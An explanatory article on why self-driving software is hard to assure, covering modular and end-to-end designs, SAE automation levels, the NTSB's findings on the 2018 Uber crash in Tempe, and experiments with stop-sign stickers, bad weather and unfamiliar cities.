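# Brittleness, opacity and intractable state spaces in autonomous driving

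## How self-driving software works and what makes it hard to assure

In a self-driving car, software steers, brakes and accelerates for long stretches of a trip. Some carmakers sell versions that a driver has to watch the whole time. A few companies run robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. The best known of these companies, Waymo, began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. It reported more than 200 million driverless miles in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

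Much self-driving software is learned from examples. Programmers cannot write rules that distinguish the pixels of a cyclist from those of a litter bin, so engineers collect and label examples, then let an optimisation procedure adjust the numbers inside a neural network (a very large mathematical function) until its outputs match the labels. This method is more accurate than hand-written rules for such tasks. However, the resulting software can fail abruptly in unfamiliar conditions, its own engineers struggle to interpret it, and a car using it will encounter more situations than anyone could list.

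### One moment in a modular system

Suppose a car is travelling at 13 metres per second (about 30 mph) on a city street. Twenty-five metres ahead, a cyclist is riding at 5 metres per second near the right-hand kerb. A parked van blocks her way, and she starts to drift left. The gap is closing at 8 metres per second, so the car would reach her in about three seconds.

A modular system splits driving into a chain of separate programs, each passing a summary to the next. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues still describe this as the predominant design in *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026). The chain starts with the sensors. Cameras capture enough colour and texture to read a sign or a traffic light. Lidar measures three-dimensional shape by timing the return of laser pulses. Radar measures speed and works through rain and fog that block a camera's view. Waymo uses all three, while Tesla relies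 on cameras alone.

Perception turns the raw data into a list of objects and a map of free space. The cyclist is listed as a bicycle with rider, 25 metres ahead and 2 metres right of the car's centre line. A single snapshot like this gives her position but not her movement. Tracking links successive snapshots of her and computes her velocity, say half a metre per second to the left. At that rate she will be almost directly in front of the car when it reaches her.

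Prediction then produces several possible futures with a probability for each: perhaps 0.8 that she rides round the van and 0.2 that she stops behind it. Planning generates candidate paths for the car and scores them, typically with a weighted sum such as

cost = w₁ × collision risk + w₂ × rule-breaking + w₃ × discomfort + w₄ × delay

and selects the cheapest. Easing off and following her costs some delay, while swinging out to overtake is cheap only if the oncoming lane is empty. Control converts the chosen path into a steering angle and brake pressure. Then the whole chain runs again, many times a second.

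Engineers like this design because they can read what passes between the stages. If the car fails to brake for a cyclist, they can check the log to see whether perception missed her or prediction got her path wrong. But each hand-over also discards information. A human driver would take a cyclist's glance over her shoulder as a sign that she was about to pull out. If the object list has fields only for position, size, speed and type, the planner never receives that information. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls such interfaces brittle and adds that developers often tune perception to detection scores that are only weakly related to good driving.

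### The same moment in an end-to-end model

An end-to-end model is one trained network, or a jointly trained chain of networks, that turns sensor data into a driving path or control commands. Well before modern deep learning, a system named ALVINN mapped road images to steering commands, and in 2016 PilotNet did the same with a network that had learned from human demonstrations. Early models output steering directly, but most current research models output a trajectory, a series of points the car should pass through over the next few seconds, because a separate program can check a trajectory for collisions before the car follows it.

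The most common way to train such a model is to have it imitate human drivers. Engineers record people driving, have the network output a path for each recorded moment, measure how far that path lies from the one the human took (the sum of squared distances, point by point), and adjust every weight in the network to reduce that distance. For the cyclist, the useful recordings show someone riding round a parked van and the driver behind slowing down. Engineers don't have to specify that a glance matters, because if glances come before swerves often enough in the data, using them lowers the error.

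Training a model to copy human drivers creates several problems. If some drivers brake behind a cyclist and others overtake her with plenty of room, the path with the smallest average squared error runs between the two, roughly where she is. Newer planners therefore output several candidate paths instead of one. Recordings of human driving also seldom show drivers in trouble. Once the model strays a little from where a human would have been, its inputs look less like the training data, its next error tends to be larger, and the errors compound. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it receives in use. Guan and colleagues also warn of shortcuts. A driver who is already slowing usually goes on slowing, so a model can score well by extending the car's present motion and making little use of the images. That would not help it respond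 to a cyclist who has only just begun to move.

An end-to-end model can still have distinct components. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes a model in which one component fuses camera, lidar and radar data into a readable list of objects and into embeddings, which are long strings of numbers with no plain meaning. The object list would include a cyclist, for example, and the embeddings could capture her glance. A slower network, trained on images and text, handles unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a clear lane. A decoder uses the outputs of both to predict what other road users will do and generate possible paths for the car. During training, corrections pass back through all these components. A separate validation layer then checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law.

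By the broad definition this is an end-to-end design, but Waymo uses the phrase only for networks that go straight from pixels to steering, which it rejects as black boxes. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Tesla, Wayve and Waabi have moved towards single networks of that kind. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems had not met the company's safety standard. This is Waymo's account of its own trials, and Axios notes that a high standard benefits Waymo because it has the longest head start.

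No one in this debate defends the old collection of small modules. Waymo says it became unmaintainable as the service grew, and that fewer, larger models get more out of the data. But Guan and colleagues point out that when a jointly trained system fails, it can be harder to find the component at fault.

### Who responds when the software cannot cope

The usual vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering body SAE International. It defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5. At Level 2, the software steers and controls speed while a human supervises and remains the driver. People ordinarily call this driver assistance, although SAE uses that name only for the simpler Level 1. From Level 3 upwards, the product is an automated driving system, meaning hardware and software that together perform the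 whole driving task while switched on. At Level 3, a person must take over when the system prompts them to. At Level 4, which includes robotaxis, nobody has to take over within stated limits. Level 5 would have no such limits.

The levels describe the role the design gives to each party, so a driver who ignores the road while a Level 2 feature is on is still the driver. That role can require someone to brake hard after an hour with nothing to do. If the software brakes for the cyclist at once, the car has 25 metres to lose its extra 8 metres per second, which takes a gentle deceleration of about 1.3 metres per second squared. If the software misses her and the driver needs two seconds to notice, 9 metres remain and the required deceleration rises to about 3.6 metres per second squared.

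A self-driving system's operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it was designed for. One of SAE's examples is low-speed freeway traffic in fair weather with good lane markings. A car can leave its domain during a trip. SAE describes a Level 3 system that needs visible lane lines and reaches a stretch where they have faded. It can cross a short gap by using its map or following the car in front, but at a longer gap it has to hand over to the human. The software therefore also has to detect when it has left the conditions it was designed for, and this perception task can go wrong like any other.

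When a driverless car cannot continue its trip, its software tries to bring it to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stopped state. This state can still be dangerous, because SAE allows the car to stop in its current path as well as on the shoulder, and other traffic may hit a car stopped in a live lane. If the car has stopped only because its software cannot interpret the scene, remote assistance may get it moving again. In SAE's example, a car stops for a large object, and a remote assistant looks through the cameras, identifies an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. The assistant only gives advice, and the software continues to drive.

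If the software itself has a safety defect, the remedy in the United States is a recall. The manufacturer formally notifies the road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), of the defect and the update that will fix it. The cars may not have to go to a workshop for the update.

### Brittleness, opacity and the state space

A brittle system performs well in familiar conditions but fails sharply after a small or unfamiliar change. *Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2022), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives an example. The centre's staff put a sticker on a stop sign, and a sign-recognition system classified the sign as the end of a speed limit. A person would still have recognized it as a stop sign. The sticker was a deliberate attack, but small changes can also arise in ordinary driving.

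Opacity is the difficulty of telling from a learned system's internals why it acted as it did or what it will do next. In a 2016 IEEE Spectrum article, *Why AI Makes It Hard to Prove That Self-Driving Cars Are Safe*, Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Philip Koopman described a case in which engineers teach a car to avoid pedestrians by having colleagues stand around in orange safety shirts. The network may have learned to detect either arms and legs or the color orange. Further tests with the same colleagues can't show which, because the results will be good either way, and inspecting the model reveals only numbers.

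The state space is the set of all situations a car can be in, including the road, the weather, other road users and the car's own condition. The same cyclist could appear in low sun, on a wet road, with a child seat on the bicycle, or in front of a car with worn brakes. Each factor multiplies the number of possible situations, which soon becomes intractable, meaning too large to enumerate, test or prove things about in any realistic time. Most of these situations are very rare, and together the rare ones are called the long tail. A big fleet still meets such situations regularly, and Waymo writes that its cars handle one-in-a-million events every week.

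Brittleness, opacity and a vast state space would each be tolerable without the other two. Brittle software would matter less if engineers could foresee its failures by inspection. They could see, for example, that a model relied on the colour orange to recognise people, and retrain it before it encountered someone in a grey coat. Opacity would matter less if engineers could test every situation. A network that opened lift doors based on a dozen switches would have only 4,096 possible inputs, so they could test them all in an afternoon without needing to understand its weights. Even a vast state space would be manageable if the software behaved smoothly, since a pass in one situation would be good evidence about similar ones. Brittle software doesn't support that inference, because a car that brakes for a cyclist at noon and at dusk may still miss her in between, when the sun shines into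 the lens.

This can happen even when the sensors work and the code runs as its programmers intended, because the design cannot handle the situation. Engineers call this a functional insufficiency, and the usual defences against failing parts, such as spare computers and backup power, do little about it.

### Requirements that nobody can write

Conventional vehicle engineering has a good method for making software safe. Engineers list the hazards, write a requirement to address each one, trace every requirement to the code that fulfils it, and test that code. One such requirement is that cruise control must switch off within a tenth of a second of the driver pressing the brake. An engineer can identify the code that does this, and a tester can press the pedal and measure the delay.

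Learned software breaks the method at its first step, writing the requirements. The trouble with machine learning, Koopman told IEEE Spectrum, is that "you don't know how to write the requirements." For example, defining a pedestrian as an upright figure with two legs leaves out a wheelchair user and a man bending to tie his shoe. A longer definition would still miss somebody in a carnival costume, and it would need exceptions for the life-size person in an advertisement on the side of a bus. Engineers turned to machine learning because nobody can write a complete requirement for this task; if someone could, a programmer could have coded it. Training images take the place of the written requirement. The Joint Research Centre observes that such data captures only some of the countless situations on the road, and nothing in the data shows which ones are missing.

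A neural network has no line of code that deals with pedestrians, because the behaviour is spread over weights that it also uses for cyclists and bins. Testers of conventional software count how many branches of the program their tests have exercised, but a typical network runs the same multiplications on every image, so a single photograph would achieve full coverage. A test can show that the model found 99.9% of the pedestrians in a certain set of pictures, but not why it missed the rest. Retraining the model to catch them may change its output on pictures it used to get right.

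A regulator can set the requirement for the car as a whole. The UN's regulation on automated driving requires performance at least equal to that of a competent human driver (UN News, 2026). That is reasonable for a car, but it doesn't specify what a network should do with a particular patch of pixels. Developers therefore make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

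Splitting the software into modules makes it easier to assure, but only up to a point. Ullrich and colleagues explain that fixed interfaces let engineers assure or update one module without repeating the work for the rest, provided that each module meets its specification. They compare two scenes with about the same free space ahead of the car. In one, traffic has jammed in the next lane of a highway. In the other, a school bus is waiting opposite a school that has just let out, and children may step from between parked cars. A perception module that reports the free space correctly meets its specification in both scenes, but keeping up speed is reasonable only on the highway. Designing the car to account for this difference makes perception, prediction and planning depend on one another in circles, and the researchers argue that module-by-module assurance then reaches its limits.

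The remaining option is to monitor the learned component. According to Ullrich and colleagues, either the component must never err or a monitor must catch its errors and intervene. Waymo's validation layer is a monitor of this kind, and some of what it enforces, such as a minimum distance from a tracked object, looks like a conventional requirement that engineers can write, trace and test. But Waymo describes the layer as AI-based too, so part of the original difficulty returns. The company also calls the layer independent, yet according to its 2025 account, the decoder that generates the paths also produces signals for validating them. If the shared perception stage misses a cyclist, the layer may be unable to check the distance to that cyclist.

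## The Uber crash in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian known to have died in a collision with a self-driving car. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own automated driving system. An Uber employee, known as the operator, sat at the wheel to take over if the software failed.

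The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber's software handled perception, prediction and planning in separate stages, so the investigators could see in the car's logs what each stage had passed to the next.

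### The last six seconds

The road was dry and the street lights were on. The car was travelling at about 44 mph (20 metres per second), just under the speed limit, in the right-hand lane. Herzberg was crossing from the left, far from any crosswalk. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres ahead, and lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later. The system then tracked her until the crash, as follows.

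| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, like all later labels) | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating several times | Along the left lane or static |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
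| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software labeled unknown objects "other." The left lane was next to the car's and carried traffic in the same direction. So until 1.5 seconds before impact, the software always predicted that Herzberg would stay out of the car's path. At 1.5 seconds, it planned to steer around her to the right. Three tenths of a second later that plan no longer worked, and the software detected an emergency for the first time. It then delayed braking for one second. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car struck Herzberg at 39 mph. The car had slowed somewhat by then, mainly because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

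### Why the software never predicted that she would cross

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its tracking history (the record of where it had been) and from a goal that depended on its label. The history reveals an object's speed and direction even if the software has mistaken a pedestrian for a bicycle.

But whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's history and treated the object as new. None of Herzberg's labels lasted much longer than a second, so the software repeatedly started again with no record of her movement. *What's my role?* (Ryan et al., 2024) attributes the missing collision warning to this loss of path information.

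The predicted path therefore depended mostly on the goal the software assigned to the object. The software generally expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. It gave an "other" object no goal and treated it as static, so it ignored the object unless the object was already in the car's path. As Herzberg's classification changed between these labels, the software predicted either that she would stay still in the next lane or that she would travel along it, and neither would have brought her in front of the car.

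Even the correct label might not have been enough. The software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from a person's observed velocity that they would cross, but only if it kept detecting them as a pedestrian. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported that the system could not classify anyone as a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. According to the NTSB's final report, however, the system could identify such people but had no crossing goal to assign to them.

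Uber's software had no goal to represent a pedestrian crossing between junctions, although this was a common hazard. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers. Uber had trained them for this with motorised dummies on a closed course. In a statement attached to the report, the NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, pointed out that over 70% of pedestrian deaths occur between intersections.

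### Action suppression and the fear of false alarms

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which the car would have to exceed either of two braking limits to avoid a collision. The first was a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), about 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity. The second was a limit of 5 metres per second cubed (m/s³) on jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes, which makes the brakes come on gradually. In an emergency, the software began what Uber called action suppression. It withheld braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when action suppression began.

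If the hazard remained after the second was up, the software calculated whether braking within the limits could still prevent the collision. If so, it braked as hard as the limits allowed. If not, it sounded an alert and started to slow the car gradually. It would not brake at its maximum to make an unavoidable crash less severe.

Together, these rules left the software little ability to handle a real emergency. Suppose a stationary obstacle is so close that stopping requires more than 7 m/s². After another second of driving towards it, stopping requires even more, so the software will not use its maximum braking then either. In this case the rules could help only if something changed in the meantime, for example if a pedestrian moved on or the software found a way around. Otherwise, the design depended on the operator.

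Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the delay because of false alarms, in which the software detects a hazard that isn't there and the car brakes or swerves violently. Even software that is rarely wrong can produce more false alarms than correct ones, because real emergencies are so rare. Suppose the software checks for emergencies ten times a second and is wrong once in every 100,000 checks. In a ten-hour day it makes 360,000 checks and produces three or four false alarms, while a real emergency might arise once in several weeks. Nearly every hard stop would then be a mistake, and these mistakes can cause injuries because the driver behind doesn't expect a car to brake hard on an empty road. In the 18 months before Herzberg's death, Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents involving its cars in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. The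 NTSB doesn't attribute these to needless braking, but they show that the test cars were at risk of being hit from behind.

Waiting filters out many phantoms, because they often disappear within a few frames while real obstacles remain. However, a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 20 metres during a one-second wait. If the developer requires more evidence before braking, the car makes fewer pointless stops but reacts later to real people. Better perception reduces both kinds of error, but at any given level of perception the developer has to trade one against the other.

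Engadget's *Uber crash reportedly caused by software that ignored objects* (2018) relayed a leak that also blamed efforts to avoid false alarms, but described a different fault: Uber had reportedly tuned its software too far towards ignoring harmless objects such as plastic bags. *Early leaks and reports on Uber weren't too long on the truth* compared such stories with the NTSB's final report and found them largely inaccurate. According to the logs, the software repeatedly mispredicted an object's path, and the delay to avoid false alarms came only at the end.

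### Whether the car could have stopped

Calculations from the NTSB's figures show how much time was lost to the mistaken predictions. A car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at a constant 7 m/s² needs 20² / (2 × 7), or about 29 metres, to stop. Uber's system limited jerk to 5 m/s³, so the brakes took 7 / 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach that deceleration. In that time the car would cover about 26 metres and slow only to about 15 metres per second. It would then need another 16 metres to stop, for a total of about 42.

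The NTSB places the car about 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash. At 2.6 seconds, when the software first labelled Herzberg a bicycle, the car was therefore roughly 48 metres away. If it had braked immediately, it could have stopped about 6 metres short of the point of impact, which left about 0.3 seconds to start braking. Braking this hard was within Uber's limits and would not have triggered action suppression. If the software had correctly predicted her path at 3.9 seconds, braking at a moderate 2.7 m/s² would have been enough.

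When the software registered an emergency, the car was 20 to 22 metres from the pedestrian. Stopping in that distance would have required a deceleration of 8.5 to 9 m/s², close to the most that police found the car could achieve on that road. Removing the one-second delay alone would have changed little, because with the brakes building up at the permitted rate, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph. If they had built up four times as fast, which Uber allowed after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 25 mph. Action suppression mattered less than the software's earlier failure, during four seconds of tracking her, to predict that she would cross.

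The car also didn't have to stop completely to avoid her, because she was walking and needed only a little more time to get clear. Volvo simulated the standard XC90's emergency braking for the investigation, and it relied on much the same effect. In the simulation, the system would have braked 1.4 seconds before impact, avoiding her in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hitting her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors and had an interest in the result. But the British organisation Thatcham Research also tested a standard XC90 on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

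Volvo's system was off on the night of the crash because Uber had set it to switch off whenever Uber's own software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brake unit could not prioritise between the systems if both commanded it to brake. These were real engineering problems, but the NTSB found that Uber had removed a layer of protection without replacing all of its capabilities.

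### The operator

The operator was the remaining protection. An inward-facing camera showed that, while the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash, the last time from about 6 seconds before impact until 1 second before. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed no interaction.

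Visibility at the site was much better than it appears in footage from the car's forward camera, where Herzberg seems to emerge from darkness about two seconds before the collision. When police recreated the scene at the same time of night, an officer driving the car slowly could see a colleague with a bicycle from 194 metres away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time to prevent the crash.

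Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to note unusual events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person with a simpler tablet, which let it run more cars. The NTSB observed that this change removed a second pair of eyes and a reminder to the operator to do her job. Supervisors rarely checked the camera footage. But Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018 and dismissed nine of them, so it knew that the rules alone were not working.

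The operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB describes her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people become less vigilant when they supervise a machine that seldom fails. The research it cites finds that people get worse at detecting failures as failures become rarer. Improving the software can therefore make human operators less effective as a backup, a problem that also affects drivers of consumer cars with driver assistance.

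According to the NTSB, the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The software's errors appear in the findings but not in the statement of probable cause. The NTSB expected a system under development to fail and judged Uber by how it had prepared for that. Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, according to Ryan et al., and the company settled with Herzberg's family.

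### Whether perception or the rules failed

The perception system clearly did badly. It never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian, and the NTSB's report does not explain why its labels kept changing. One guess is that a person walking beside a bicycle shares features with both a pedestrian and a cyclist, but that would not explain the label "vehicle". If the system had identified her correctly and kept that label, the software could have used her observed velocity to predict the crossing, so better perception alone might have saved her.

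The hand-written rules were nevertheless more to blame. The sensors located Herzberg in good time, and her successive positions showed that she was crossing. But when the classifier changed its label for her, a rule discarded those positions. The rule may have had a sensible purpose. If a label changes because the tracker has confused two nearby objects, the old positions belong to something else, and keeping them would produce a false path. But this reasoning holds only if each object keeps the same label, which the classifier could not guarantee.

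Later research shows how demanding this assumption was. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) uses the Tempe crash to argue for precise, checkable requirements on perception, such as classifying an object correctly in at least four out of five frames. Uber's classifier would have failed this requirement in testing. But under Uber's rule, a classifier that met it could still have wiped the tracking history twice in every five frames, because one wrong frame changes the label twice, once into the error and once out of it. To prevent this, the requirement would have had to rule out almost all changes of label, or the prediction stage would have had to tolerate them.

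The software could also have treated the unstable labels as a warning. *Fast or Accurate?* (2022) argues that Uber's car had no robust strategy for resolving conflicting information, and that slowing down to gain time would probably have been safe because no other cars were on the road. The argument is persuasive for this crash, but in dense traffic, where labels may change often, the same policy would bring back the problem of false alarms. Even so, easing off the accelerator by mistake is much less serious than making an emergency stop by mistake.

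Blaming two parts of the software leaves out the company that combined them. *Learning from the failure of autonomous and intelligent systems* (Macrae, 2021) analyses the public investigation reports and identifies five sources of risk: technological, structural, organisational, epistemic and cultural. At the time of the crash, Uber's self-driving division had no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. Nobody was specifically responsible for assessing what would happen if the software's object labels were unstable while Volvo's automatic emergency braking was off and the operator was looking at her phone.

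Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Its software now kept an object's history when its label changed and could treat pedestrians as intending to cross between junctions. Uber removed action suppression, allowed hard braking to make a crash less severe and raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³. It changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. It also put a second person back in the car, installed a camera system that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds, and set up a separate safety department.

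The company reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay. But that result came from a short route at low speed, so it doesn't show that the delay had been unnecessary at 45 mph.

Uber also ran the sensor data from the crash through software from September 2018. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the company said that the new version correctly classified Herzberg at about 88 metres, predicted that she would cross and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. The test covered only the scene that Uber's engineers had most reason to get right, and it can't show how much of the improvement came from better perception, because the new version contained other changes besides the corrected rules.

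## Experiments on brittleness in learned driving

The NTSB examined Uber's software in detail only after it failed and someone died. Researchers can look for such weaknesses beforehand by changing one thing at a time, such as the markings on a sign, the weather in a recording or the city the car drives in, and measuring how much worse the software performs. They have also worked out why models that copy human drivers are prone to this kind of failure.

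### Stickers on stop signs

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) reports the best-known of these experiments. The researchers computed a pattern that looked like street art and put it on a real stop sign using a few black and white stickers. They photographed the sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. A neural network that could distinguish 17 kinds of American sign classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign in every photograph. The researchers then filmed the sign with a smartphone while driving towards it at up to 20 mph. The network made the same error in 84.8% of the frames they sampled, although it classified every frame of an unaltered sign correctly.

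The experiment tested a classifier, not a car. The researchers had full access to the network when they designed the pattern, and they cropped each image by hand to show the sign. When they cropped the images partly at random, the share classified as 45 mph fell to about 70%, though the network still mislabeled 90% of them. Many of the errors were also by small margins. At one position the network gave the speed limit a confidence of 39% and the stop sign 30%, and a car could slow down when the result is that close.

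Small changes can have this effect because a classifier adds up evidence from thousands of pixels and picks the label with the highest total. Imagine a simple classifier that takes 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and multiplies each by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01. Suppose the total for one photograph favours "stop" over "speed limit" by 0.5. Random speckle that shifts each pixel by 0.01 hardly matters, because the shifts mostly cancel out. But if every pixel shifts by 0.01 in whichever direction favours "speed limit", the shifts add up to 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1, and the label flips. A person would barely notice a 1% change in brightness. Stickers change fewer pixels by larger amounts. Real networks are more complicated, but they often respond to small changes much as a weighted sum does. Ordinary training doesn't remove the weakness, because ordinary photographs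 almost never contain such a coordinated change.

Commercial cars have proved much harder to mislead. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from best-selling brands in the United States. They reproduced three published methods of hiding a sign from a network, including Eykholt and colleagues' method. Carmakers keep their software secret, so the researchers computed the patterns on two public networks and tested whether the effect carried over to the cars. Using only the signs each car could recognise, they tested 30 combinations of car, sign, method and network, with three runs of each at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. In 28 combinations, the car displayed the sign correctly every time. In the other two, the same car missed the stop sign on all three runs. The attacks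 therefore succeeded in 6.7% of combinations, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers for patterns carried over to a different network.

Part of the explanation may lie outside the neural network. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove on. Three of the four cars still had the sign and its location in memory. A car with such a memory needs to detect a sign only once on its approach, so a sticker that hides the sign has to work every time. If the sticker works with probability x at each of m separate moments, it works overall with probability xᵐ, which is about 3% for x = 0.5 and m = 5. The same memory makes a fake sign more effective, because one false detection is enough. The probability of at least one is 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ, or about 97% for the same values.

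These formulas treat the moments as independent. But a network that misses a sign in one frame will probably miss it in the next, so the true figure for hiding a sign is likely to be above 3%. Memory can't explain the whole result, because the one car without it resisted every sticker, and the car that missed the stop sign had memory. The low speed also gave these cars many more chances to recognise a sign. At 5 mph a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres before a sign, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph.

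The obvious remedy is to train the network on altered signs with correct labels. This works best against alterations that resemble those in the training data, and an attacker can compute a new pattern that fools the retrained network. A car can also check the signs its camera detects against a stored map, which stickers don't affect, but the map will lack temporary signs that a road crew has just put up.

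### Fog, glare and unfamiliar cities

Fog and glare occur without an attacker, and federal investigations of Tesla crashes have looked at poor visibility. Most research on such conditions uses open-loop tests, in which the model plans a path for each moment of a recorded drive and a program compares that path with the one in the recording. The model's plans don't affect the rest of the recording. In a closed-loop test, the model controls a real or simulated car, so its decisions change what its sensors receive next.

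*GraphWorld* (2026) tested planners on recordings with artificial snow, rain and fog. SparseDrive, an established planner, scored between 0.30 and 0.36 on the benchmark's collision measure, where lower is better. The paper's own planner, which predicts how the scene will develop, scored 0.16 to 0.17, roughly half SparseDrive's score but still about twice its score of 0.08 on clean images.

Other results suggest that general knowledge from text and images helps. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) measured planners' collision rates with corrupted sensor data relative to their rates in normal conditions. Planners built on language models stayed within about 100% to 200%, while a planner outside that group reached 908% in extreme weather. But this ratio can make a weak model look robust. OpenEMMA stayed below 100% because its collision rate in normal conditions was already so high that it had little room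 to rise.

In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) disturbed the sensor data of a Volkswagen Passat as it drove, to find out whether open-loop results predict what happens on a road. They used 41 kinds of camera disturbance and 31 kinds of lidar disturbance at several strengths. The car drove at 20 km/h along a public street with three curves, parked cars and no lane markings. In the camera tests, a small end-to-end network steered the car. It had been trained on 292,000 images gathered on the same street, so the disturbance was the main thing new to it.

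The open-loop scores predicted the car's behaviour poorly. Simulated raindrops on the camera produced an average steering error of 0.80 in the recordings, yet the car completed the route with the raindrops at full strength. JPEG compression produced an error of 0.35, but at the three highest of five strengths the car turned too sharply and failed. The car also collided near the end of the route with a filter that had produced an error of 0.10. An average over a recording gives every frame equal weight, but on the road a brief error in a curve can matter more than a longer one on a straight. The team made 119 runs on the road across several dozen disturbances, so chance may explain some individual results.

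The lidar tests used a modular system and showed a similar mismatch. Under one kind of noise, the system still made 96% of its usual detections, but the car failed at all three noise strengths. When lidar points were randomly removed, the system made only 74% of its usual detections, yet the car completed every run. Lambertenghi and colleagues noticed that parked vehicles briefly vanished from the list of objects during real drives. They think this kept the planner from settling on a stable path, much as changing labels disrupted Uber's predictions in Tempe. The program that detected these vehicles grouped lidar points by simple geometry and used no neural network, so brittleness isn't confined to learned software.

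Lambertenghi and colleagues retrained the camera network on the original training images plus one altered copy of each, with a randomly chosen disturbance. They then tested it with mud on the windscreen, raindrops, glare, a wet road and heavy cloud. They report that the retrained network drove better than before in such conditions and equally well in normal ones. They made three runs per condition on the same street, so the result doesn't show how the network would handle these conditions elsewhere.

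Moving a model to another city changes many things at once, including the road layout, the signs and the habits of other drivers. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) trained SparseDrive only on recordings from Boston and tested it on three districts of Singapore, where people drive on the left. The table gives the average distance between the model's path and the human driver's, and the share of planned paths that would have led to a collision. It also shows the results when the model adapted itself during the test.

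| Place | Path error (metres) | With adaptation | Collisions (%) | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 | – | 0.01 | – |
| Holland Village | 1.32 | 1.25 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| One-North | 1.06 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Queenstown | 1.08 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

Path errors roughly doubled in Singapore, and collisions rose at least tenfold from a very low base. One-North and Queenstown had almost the same path error, but One-North had more than four times as many collisions, which is another reason to distrust path error as a measure of safety. Adaptation recovered 10% to 36% of the lost accuracy.

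More varied training data also partly helps. *To Route or to Adapt?* (2026) trained a small add-on for an existing planner on recordings from three cities, then tested the planner on a fourth. With Singapore as the fourth city, the add-on reduced the planner's average sideways error from 8.64 metres to 5.60. Some of what the add-on learned from the other cities therefore carried over to Singapore, though the remaining error is still wider than a traffic lane.

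### Scenes that the training data left out

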